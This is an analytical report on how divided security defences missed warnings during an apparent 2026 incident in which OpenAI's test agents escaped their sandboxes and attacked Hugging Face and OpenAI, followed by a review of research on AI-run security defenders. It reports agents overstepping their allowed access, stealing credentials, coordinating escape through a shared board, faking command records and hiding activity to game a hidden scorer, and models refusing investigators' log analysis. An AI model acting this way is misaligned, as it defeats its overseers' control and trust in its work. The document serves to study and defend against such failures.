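OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong on four occasions, three of them at a weekend.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network and using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
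| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken control of the server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts connected with the server | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The May sighting alone would have been hard to act on. Agents often cheat during training, usually by finding answers on public websites, so one more case was a weak sign. But acting on it might have had an unusually large effect, because the research model was in training while the board existed, and OpenAI believes the training reinforced the habit of using such channels.

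By 27 June the on-call staff knew about the board and had traced the scanning to ExploitGym. Letting the test continue was mainly an error of judgement, since the people who had the evidence also advised on the response. However, agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the day before, and staff apparently did not find them until July. That delay was probably due to a seam. New administrators on a package server are rare, so comparing the alert with the server's list of accounts would have caused few false alarms. Closing the seam would have led to the 5 July discovery eight days earlier, but it would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also restarted its tests more cautiously.

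The clearest seam at OpenAI came after 5 July. Responders removed the agents' shared credential and blocked the flaws they had found, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. If they had, they would have seen that agents in separate sandboxes were pooling their discoveries, so closing one flaw would leave many agents searching together for the next. They could have kept the tests off or cut the agents' access to the server, as OpenAI did on 20 July. Either step would have delayed research, but staff had already confirmed the compromise, so a false alarm was not a concern. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it again.

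Even here, the test for a seam is only probably met, because the on-call staff who knew about the board in June let the agents carry on, and the leaders might have done the same if they had known.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an ordinary operational failure. OpenAI put models trained to exploit software in separate sandboxes, then gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. He is right that better isolation could have prevented the escape without anyone having to combine evidence. But he also points out that sandbox designers normally assume somebody will get out, so they add monitoring. The missed warnings were therefore a second failure, though better isolation would have made them less important.

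### Reasoning that nobody was monitoring

OpenAI's account records no alert from when testing resumed until 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI had evidence in plain language, because it kept the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. On finding the board, one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes this quotation. It reports an inquiry by members of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

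OpenAI had monitored chains of thought mainly in its internal coding agents and paid less attention to research tests. It claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This report counts stored evidence that no rule examines as a weak detector. OpenAI's claim deserves less weight because the company revised the system with hindsight after the incident and gives no false alarm rate for it. But staff had known about the board since at least June, so before the tests resumed they could have written a rule to look for agents messaging one another.

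Such a rule would have worked better on the agents' reasoning than on the server's files. The first board consisted of notes in files, while the July board used folder names, so a file rule written for the first would have missed the second. In their reasoning, the agents described both boards in ordinary words.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

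| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 17:34 | An agent completes its assigned test |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

Calder's original response time of 77 minutes would have been quick enough to prevent everything the table lists after the alert. OpenAI had the evidence and the authority to act, so the delay counts as a seam unless such alerts were too common to treat as urgent. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitor. It expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule suits a research test, which staff can easily restart after a false alarm.

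### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face's accounts raise the separate question of whether its tools failed to connect the evidence or failed to alert anyone. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model helps to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals flagged the compromise. The company also says it has fixed its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old arrangement was less reliable at weekends.

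Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Commentators describe its findings on detection differently. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of the defence produced signals, but that nothing correlated them during the attack and nobody raised the alert's severity as they should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the AI tools did correlate the signals, but then failed to escalate the alert to the on-call team.

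The software most likely connected at least some of the signals but gave the result too low a severity to page anyone. That fits the first statement, the repair, Tech Trenches' account and noze's account of the severity. If noze is also right about correlation, there was an earlier seam between the detectors and the correlator. In both versions, Hugging Face had signals during the attack that did not reach a responder promptly.

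The weekend offered several chances to limit the damage.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents had achieved at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained credentials from a data-processing worker |
| Saturday, 16:07 | Run their own commands on a worker |
| Saturday, 19:53 | Full control of a machine |
| Saturday, 22:43 | Administrative access to several internal clusters |
| Sunday 12 July, by 17:28 | Copied a large private file of test data |
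| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded source code |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action |

If a detector had paged someone when the first command ran on Saturday, Calder's 77-minute process would have cut the agents off by 17:24, more than two hours before they controlled a whole machine. A page at the same time on Sunday could still have protected the source code. Either way, Hugging Face would also have had to revoke the credentials that agents had been taking since early Saturday. It had the authority to do all this, and did so on Monday. The failure therefore meets the test for a seam if similar combinations of signals were rare on ordinary weekends. That is plausible, but the accounts above do not give the figures needed to confirm it.

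The case for a seam before Saturday is weaker. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' early exploration appeared as low-confidence probes, each below Hugging Face's threshold for escalation. Combining the probes might have exposed the agents. But a public website receives probes from many strangers, so a rule that combined weak ones could have produced far more alerts than anyone could read.

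Luck also limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday. They think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know which one. As a result, Hugging Face was shutting out far fewer agents by Monday.

### What the 17,600 actions measure

The most quoted number from the incident is the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered for 9 to 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's explanation of the number. The agents had been working from a hijacked sandbox on another company's service. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and then matched them with its own records. Because the number relies partly on those retrieved logs, it should not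 be read as 17,600 chances to notice the intruder.

Hugging Face could not have seen much of this activity as it happened. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the 17,600 actions (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first malicious dataset worked. These included the escape from OpenAI and the building of a command channel elsewhere. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

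Other evidence was in Hugging Face's logs but unreadable, because the agents had split up and scrambled what they sent. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the company recovered after reproducing the scrambling key. A live detector would also have struggled to read the contents, but it could still have noticed that a data-processing worker was doing something unusual.

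### Two companies with parts of one case

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agents' messages and reasoning, including stolen credentials posted on the board | Strange behaviour on its own machines, and traces of where the agents came from |
| Authority | Stop the tests | Revoke credentials and cut off access |

Either company could have interrupted the intrusion using only its own evidence and authority, so the handoff between them mattered less during the attack than the failures inside each one. A warning from OpenAI would have been most useful on 10 July, because about 19 hours passed between an agent finding the tokens and the first success against Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not noticed the tokens on the board, so it had nothing to pass on.

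Hugging Face might also have found the tokens itself, since they were in a public dataset on its own platform. Searching public datasets for tokens should cause few false alarms, because the company can check whether a token works. Such a search would have been a better detector within one company, although the agents might have found other exposed tokens elsewhere.

The two companies were in contact by 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Neither is known to have suspected at the time that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

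Even the alert on 19 July did not reveal the connection at first. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.

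An exact match between stolen credentials is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two attacks, and is almost never a false alarm. Comparing these details on 17 July would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the intrusion was over, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That would make the handoff a seam if Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then, which is unclear from the published dates.

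The match was possible because the agents shared resources, so the same storage account and credentials appeared in both companies' investigations. Sharing had also helped the attack spread. When one agent showed that the malicious dataset worked, the proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The volume of the agents' activity also helped expose the attack, because it crashed OpenAI's server on 4 July and the outage led staff to the compromise.

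### AI models that refused to help the investigators

When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it sent the evidence to advanced models hosted by other companies. The evidence included real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The company says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the stolen credentials in the evidence never left its systems. The analysis also involved separating real damage from decoy activity, which would have been slow by hand.

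According to Hugging Face, the refusals happened during the log analysis, after its tools had flagged the intrusion, so they probably delayed the investigation more than the containment. On that evidence, the refusals do not pass the test for a seam. They would matter more in an attack where responders needed log analysis to find all the intruder's footholds.

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research ran into the same kind of safeguards at OpenAI. OpenAI solved this by giving them GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off, but most companies cannot expect such help during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not argue for removing the safeguards. SANS also does not consider asking a supplier for an exception an adequate fallback.

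### Whether the agents exploited the division knowingly

An attacker targets a seam when it chooses an action because it expects one part of the defence not to pass on, or act on, what that part detects. A seam can also help an attacker that doesn't know about it. Investigators usually have to infer from a human intruder's behaviour whether the intruder targeted a seam, but the agents' chains of thought offer more direct evidence.

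Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand ExploitGym's scorer, the program that marks the test.

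To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string that it could normally get only by breaking into a target program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate these strings without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped that other test results at Hugging Face would reveal how this check worked. OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they generated.

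This is good evidence that agents can study a hidden check and plan around what it observes. They discussed which records the scorer would read, and some reasoned that it would see their commands but perhaps not their thoughts. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others information about the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. Whenever the investigators saw agents explain why they wanted to alter transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

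The evidence that agents targeted the failed handoffs is much weaker. The agents benefited when OpenAI's leaders did not know about the board and when Hugging Face's alert did not page anyone, but they did not need to know either fact to benefit. The weekend timing could also be a coincidence, since an agent found the tokens on Friday and the malicious dataset worked the next morning. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday, one of them attributed the errors to maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait. An agent that was following the defenders' response would probably have recognised that it had been shut out.

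The agents hid some of their activity from Hugging Face. They encrypted stolen data, and one of them gave a malicious change to the company's code a harmless description. An intruder can do both without knowing how the defence is divided. The agents also had opportunities to learn more about the defence. By Sunday they had working tokens for Hugging Face's staff messaging system, where they might have found discussions among the security team. The secrets they read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Having this access is not evidence that they used it to study the defenders.

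In at least one case, agents deliberately exploited a mismatch between two parts of a system. OpenAI's package server interpreted a specially written request one way when fetching a file and another way when storing it. An agent used this to store a doctored file under a trusted name, although OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the file. The trick resembles the evasions that Ptacek and Newsham studied, but it relied on a bug in the server's software, not on an alert getting lost between defenders.

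These conclusions about motive are provisional. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. They could have missed an agent that had reasoned about Hugging Face's on-call arrangements. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

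Agents with a reason to study a security team might try the same methods that these agents used on the scorer. They would have less information, because companies seldom publish their on-call arrangements, whereas the published ExploitGym paper described its scoring. Even with that paper, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

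## Evidence that integrated AI defenders close seams

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had evidence of the July intrusion before either company acted on it. An AI defender that could read all of a company's records might have connected that evidence and responded sooner. But vendors and researchers use "integrated" to describe several different arrangements.

| Degree of integration | What is joined | What stays separate |
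|---|---|---|
| Shared data | All records go to one store | People and scripts search the store and decide what to do |
| Investigating agent | One AI agent chooses its own searches across all the records and judges the case | A person or another tool contains the attack |
| Acting agent | The same agent also contains the attack | Perhaps approval for the most drastic actions |

An acting agent is fully an integrated agentic defender. Some systems do not fit neatly into one row. *ProvAgent* (2026) criticises an earlier system for using a language model only as an adviser in a fixed workflow. The model could write reports about alerts but had no authority to investigate them. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), several coordinated models query log sources to put an alert in context, but they follow a set structure and are not fully autonomous.

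### How an investigating agent handles a weak alert

Suppose Calder gives an agent the 02:14 alert about the payroll clerk's foreign sign-in. The agent would work roughly as follows.

1. It forms two hypotheses, that the clerk is travelling or that a thief has the password, and works out which records would distinguish them.
2. It retrieves the full login record and the clerk's history from the identity detector. This addresses the seam created by information that the alert leaves out.
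3. It searches the cloud, endpoint and network records, and matches the clerk's account to the addresses and machines in them. This addresses the seam between domains.
4. It looks back over several weeks for related activity, which addresses the seam between time windows if Calder still has the logs.
5. It updates its judgement after each search.
6. It ends the clerk's sessions or pages the engineer. Only an agent that may end the sessions itself removes the seam between detection and authority, because the engineer may be asleep.

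None of these steps closes the seam between Calder and its payroll supplier. To close it, the agent would also need access to the mailbox where the supplier's warning arrived.

The updating in step 5 can use odds. Suppose one such alert in 100 is a theft, so the odds are 1 to 99. The full login record shows a device the clerk has never used, which is 20 times as likely if a thief has the account. The cloud records show a large payroll download within the hour, which is 15 times as likely. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the odds become 300 to 99, or a 75% chance of theft.

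The agent then searches the endpoint records for strange programs and finds none. If a thief would leave such a record 60% of the time and an innocent clerk 10%, the empty search lowers the chance of theft from 75% to 57%. But if the activity took place entirely in the cloud, the endpoint detector could not have recorded it, so the chance should stay at 75%. An agent therefore has to know what each search could have found.

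### The missing comparison

A good analyst would follow the same steps, so an AI agent may improve a defence simply by doing this for every alert at any hour. Suppose Calder tried three arrangements, with these invented results:

| Defence | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Separate tools and a human analyst | 40% |
| Separate tools, with an AI agent for each | 65% |
| One AI agent with all the data and authority | 70% |

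AI accounts for 25 points of the improvement here and integration for only five. If an experiment tested only the top and bottom rows, all 30 points would appear to come from integration. To isolate the effect of integration, an experiment needs to give the divided defence the same AI model, telemetry, total authority and computing budget as the integrated one. The attack also has to leave evidence in different parts of the defence, or there is no seam to close.

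### AI defenders against an AI attacker

An experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* partly resembles this design. An attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to collect flags, which are markers placed on target machines. The researchers tested the agent on networks of 6 and 30 machines, first undefended and then with defenders running on the same model.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Defender's cost | Flags taken, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
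|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | None | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 | $11 | 0 | $63 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | $2.81 | 0 | $1.31 |

The separate agents did not coordinate, yet they did as well as the one that controlled everything. The only measured advantage of central control was lower cost. That advantage almost disappeared when a smaller model defended the larger network, where one central agent cost $2.05 and 30 separate agents cost $2.15.

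This is weak evidence against integration, because both arrangements got the best possible score, with no flags stolen. Neither had to combine evidence to do so, because the defenders tightened security on every machine within minutes. On the larger network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable, but the score counted only stolen flags, not whether staff could still use the servers. Each separate agent also had full authority over its own machine, so the divided defence had no seam between detection and authority either.

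The researchers then used two more complex networks, of about 20 and 15 machines, from a company that runs military and government exercises. Here a team of defending agents had administrators' passwords, a map of the network, access to the central monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start.

On a simulated company network with no defenders, the attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours. Against the defenders, it took over six machines in about 12 hours, but still gained control of the company's accounts, using a new password it found in the defence's own logs. The figure of 11 comes from the attacker's better session of two without defenders. In the other, it also took over only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The delay is therefore better evidence of the defenders' effect than the number of machines.

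On a network shared by two organisations, the defenders detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, before it had taken over any machines. Without defenders, the attacker took over 16 machines, but this took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended session ended after seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took over only three machines. When a smaller model defended this network, it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, but the attacker still made no progress. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

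These two exercises compared AI defenders with no active defender. They show that agents with access to central records can slow an attack and sometimes stop it, but they do not test integration. They also provide little evidence about quiet attackers, because the attacking agent, despite instructions to be stealthy, scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts.

### One agent or several roles

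Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *COHORT*. They recorded an attack on an imitation company network, asked AI agents to change the network's settings, and ran the same attack again. A change counted as working if it blocked at least one more step of the attack and the compromised machine could still reach another local machine and the internet.

The tests covered four attacks on three networks and produced 1,782 attempted changes. All arrangements used GPT-5.4 mini with the same information and access to the same devices. The last column below shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

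| Arrangement | Attempts that worked | Cost per attempt | Cost per working change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 10.7% | $0.09 | $0.84 |
| Separate agents propose and implement | 38.6% | $0.22 | $0.57 |
| As above, with a critic whose advice leads to revisions | 46.7% | $0.47 | $1.01 |

Dividing the work among specialised roles greatly improved the success rate. Some of the improvement may come from extra computing, since the full team cost about five times as much per attempt as the single agent. A single agent that spent the same money on more attempts would have produced slightly more working changes than the full team. Still, the lowest cost per working change came from dividing the work but leaving out the critic's revisions.

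This is a good reason not to assume that one agent should do every job, but it is not evidence that a company should keep its telemetry separate, because every arrangement started from the same account of the attack. The work also took place after the attack, so no alert had to reach a responder in time, and the attack followed a fixed script that could not adapt.

The failures show that having all the information does not guarantee an effective defence. Changes to individual machines' permissions and login settings worked 63% of the time, compared with 6% for traffic rules on network devices. Many of the traffic rules were correctly written but placed where the attack did not pass, or after another rule that had already let the traffic through.

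### Agents that stop looking too soon

Other tests measure investigation alone. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents one alert at a time and let them search a live log platform before they decided whether to dismiss or escalate it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to an attack.

Of five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all tested with GPT-4.1, the simplest did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It ran up to three searches and then decided. The others searched repeatedly, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed their own decisions, and missed more.

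Many of the misses followed empty searches. An agent that chose each search based on the results of the last dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Some of the alerts with empty searches may have been harder, so the gap does not prove that the agent misread the empty results. But none of the five methods included a check that the search had been sufficient before an alert was dismissed. An agent with access to every log can therefore still miss an attack as a divided defence does, by never looking at the relevant record.

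Reviewing its own work did not help an agent either. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the investigation among four agents. One plans it and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, and a third challenges the verdict without seeing the planner's private reasoning. The fourth, a judge, makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, and it requires a more complete investigation to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

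That is a large improvement with the same model and data, but the test was easier than it looks. The researchers designed AIDA after studying mistakes on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but it means the sample hardly tests whether an agent can combine evidence from different domains.

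Attacks were also unusually common in the sample. AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the Illinois research centre, where the team faced nearly 14,000 alerts a day, the same rate would produce about 160 false escalations for every one or two real ones.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests the joining step more directly. It has 7,542 questions about records in 57 log tables from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. The researchers connected related evidence in a graph, and a language model wrote questions from pairs of points on it. An agent is given one point as background and must search the logs to find the other. A high score would be good evidence that an agent can follow a chain between data sources, but it would not show how much better the agent did than separate agents with a few tables each, because every agent can search the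 whole database.

CyberSOCEval, another benchmark from 2025, covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that it largely reduces a SOC's work to multiple-choice questions, so a model doesn't have to find evidence in raw records. In *OrgForge-IT*'s own benchmark on insider threats, agents read 51 days of simulated records through a seven-day sliding window, which makes that benchmark more relevant to the seam between time windows.

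*OrgForge-IT* also cites work in which agents that combined email, server and network activity raised substantially fewer false alarms than tools that used one source. This is closer to a test of integration, but a tool with one source has less evidence than separate tools that together cover all three. A fair comparison would be with three separate tools whose alerts go to a correlator.

### Competitions between divided defenders

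Some researchers train defenders in simulated networks using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. The CAGE challenges are public competitions for such defenders and include both central and divided designs.

In the second challenge, one defender could cover an entire small company network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) found that hierarchical defenders, which organise their decisions in levels, did best. In the fourth challenge, five defenders split a network of seven security zones between them and receive a single team score, according to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024).

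Each of the five agents observes only its own zones and can send the others eight-bit messages. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) used two bits for each zone. One indicated whether any machine there was compromised, and the other distinguished an all-clear from no message. Calder could use that second bit, because its correlator cannot distinguish a detector with nothing to report from a broken one.

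The two challenges use different networks and scoring rules, so their scores cannot show whether the central or the divided defence is better. The fourth challenge subtracts points when users cannot work, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) notes that this includes disruption caused by the defenders themselves. The agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* made every server unreachable, which would have lost them many points under the fourth challenge's rules.

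Even comparisons within the fourth challenge need care. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the challenge's two reference defenders and found a gap of about 51 points between them. About 40 of those came from a one-point penalty, missing from the challenge's published reward tables, for each order to restore a machine. Two runs of the same defender could differ by up to 15 points. Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables that compare defenders or attackers, and none gave enough detail to make its numbers comparable.

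The closest test of integration is *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), which compares two ways of training a team of defenders. QMix uses the state of the whole network during training. In DIAL, each defender trains only on what it can observe in its own part of the network and learns to send messages to the others.

The DIAL defenders took longer to learn, and their disadvantage grew when monitoring missed the attacker more often. This fits the theory that pooling evidence helps most when each detector's own evidence is weak. The DIAL team did better when defenders could respond to a message by examining their own machines more closely. A company with separate tools could copy this by having an alert from one tool trigger a deeper search by another.

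The games lasted only 30 or 60 turns, and the networks were small. QMix normally uses information about the whole network only during training, after which each defender acts on its own observations. The result is therefore better evidence for training defenders on pooled data than for running a single central defender.

Separate defence agents can also learn to close a seam by communicating. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a firewall agent could see only which parts of the network were blocked. Another agent detected a scan in one part of the network and alerted the firewall agent, which then blocked that part. This closed the seam between detecting a threat and having the authority to block it, without giving either agent the other's data or powers. The example shows that such a handoff can work, but not how reliable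 it would be against a careful intruder.

### Evidence from working SOCs

Tests in working SOCs are rarer. The fullest evidence comes from *SherAgent*, an investigating agent that university researchers and staff of Tencent's security lab tested at a large internet company. It starts from an alert and searches process, file and network records to find how the attacker got in. If a search finds nothing useful, the agent widens it, for example by searching for a file by its folder's name.

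In one case, a program had contacted a malicious address, but the logs had no record linking the program to the script it was running. *SherAgent* found a command that had renamed a downloaded text file as a script, and traced the attack back to the download. A method that followed only recorded links would have stopped at the missing record.

The system has processed 53,849 real alerts. People checked 980 of its investigations, ten a day, and judged more than 96% of them successful. The system takes less than four minutes per investigation, at a cost of under $0.10, while an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers also compared it with the SOC's previous AI tool on 200 selected cases, running each system three times.

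| Measure | Previous AI tool | SherAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Found how the attacker got in, in 175 solvable cases | 61% | 92% |
| Claimed success in 25 unsolvable cases | 17 to 22 | 2 or 3 |
| Gave the same result in all three runs | 67% | 89% |

The researchers chose the unsolvable cases because the previous tool had wrongly claimed to solve them, so the row for those cases exaggerates that tool's weakness. The daily checks are fairer evidence for *SherAgent*, although its developers were evaluating their own system.

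Both tools could search the company's logs, so the improvement came from a better method of investigation, not integration. The success rate also measures only whether the agent found the attacker's entry point, not whether anyone then stopped the attack. About 40% of the alerts in the researchers' earlier study recurred often, some for more than a week, which suggests that the SOC had failed to find or close many entry points. A drop in those recurring alerts after the agent was introduced would be better evidence that it had closed a seam.

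Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) report in *CORTEX* that a team of specialised agents raised substantially fewer false alarms than single agents across a range of company scenarios. Like the tests of AIDA, their study compares ways of organising AI investigators. They also released a dataset of investigations from working SOCs. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company, so independent replication would be valuable.

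Vendors' claims of faster investigation are weaker evidence than either study unless someone has checked the tools' conclusions. At the internet company, the previous AI tool had reported a high success rate, but a manual audit in January 2026 confirmed only 64.7%. The tool had produced plausible reports with false conclusions, and a fast but false report could lead a SOC to close a case while the intruder was still inside.

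*SherAgent* succeeded less often on days when attackers repeatedly triggered the same alerts, because the company had already deleted the logs of the attackers' first steps, which any investigator would have needed.

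## Ways integration can move a seam instead of closing it

Missing logs hamper any defender, but other weaknesses may appear only because a company has integrated its defence.

Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks argues in an SC Media column that the main problem is how companies stitch their separate tools together. He writes that "fragmented stacks are often catastrophic" against an attacker that moves in real time, and he recommends a unified view of telemetry with automated response. A common reply is that integration only moves the weakness from one boundary to another.

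### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the relocation claim is that some weaknesses remain after integration, including some that integration created. A single documented example would establish it. The strong form is that integration makes the attacker's task no harder. To establish that, researchers would have to let the same attackers adapt to a divided defence and an integrated one that have the same telemetry and tolerance for false alarms, then compare how often the attackers succeed and what resources they need.

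Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has three ways to steal Calder's payroll files.

| Route | Chance of success before integration | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Act while the engineer is asleep | 40% | 5% |
| Use a login stolen from the payroll supplier | 15% | 15% |
| Mislead the new AI agent | Not available | 10% |

An intruder who knows these figures picks the route most likely to work, so integration cuts the chance of success from 40% to 15%. The weak form is true here because integration created a new route, but the strong form is false. If misleading the agent worked 40% of the time, the strong form would also be true. If the supplier's login had worked 40% of the time both before and after integration, integration would not have helped Calder against this intruder, but only because Calder had left an old seam open.

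### Several agents sold as one defender

A product sold as a single AI defender may contain several agents. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* describes an "agentic SOC" in which one agent triages alerts, another hunts for attacks that existing defences have missed, and a third writes detection rules. Playbooks then carry out much of the response. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the triage agent had handled more than 5 million alerts in a year and that the hunting and rule-writing agents were entering preview.

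Each of these parts has to pass information to the next. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that the triage agent gives the playbook a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence score and other outputs. In its example, the playbook isolates the machine after a true positive, closes the alert after a high-confidence false positive, and sends less certain cases to an analyst. Calder's detectors passed on a label and a severity in much the same way. If the agent confidently mistakes a real attack for a false positive, the playbook closes the alert before anyone reads the investigation, although the full record remains available.

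*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* tests what such handoffs can lose. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents invented office tasks in which a condition forbade an action, such as sending a document before a security review had approved it. One agent correctly identified the condition, a second wrote a handoff message, and a third chose what to do without seeing the original policy. When the message stated the condition directly, the third agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, the message weakened or lost the condition 97% of the time, and the third agent took the forbidden action 32% of the time. Often the message still mentioned the missing approval but presented it as a formality.

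At Calder, a triage agent might conclude that nobody should reconnect a laptop until the clerk has a new password. If the new password appears in the summary only as a recommendation, the response agent may reconnect the laptop while the thief can still log in.

The rates do not predict how often a security product would fail, because Sun and colleagues chose kinds of message that were likely to weaken a condition and told the third agent to treat a mere caveat as no obstacle. Their repairs are more informative. They took 64 damaged messages that led to forbidden actions 85% of the time and added four items: an order to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. This reduced forbidden actions to zero. Telling the third agent to check its authorisation, without repairing the messages, reduced them to 1.6%. So a test that checks only the final action can miss a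 faulty handoff, which may cause harm later when a less careful agent reads the same message.

Dividing evidence among agents causes a different problem. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 decisions to make. The agents in each group shared some facts, which favoured a wrong answer, and each also had facts of its own. Only the combined facts made the right answer clear. Across 15 models, groups were right 30% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 81% of the time.

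People have the same difficulty, but on three of the tasks they lost less by it.

| | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 39% | 60% |
| Agents running on GPT-4.1 | 23% | 73% |

The agents reasoned better than the people when they had all the facts, but were worse at pooling the facts when each had only some of them. A company that replaces three human specialists with three AI specialists could therefore get better judgement from each specialist and still make the seams between them worse.

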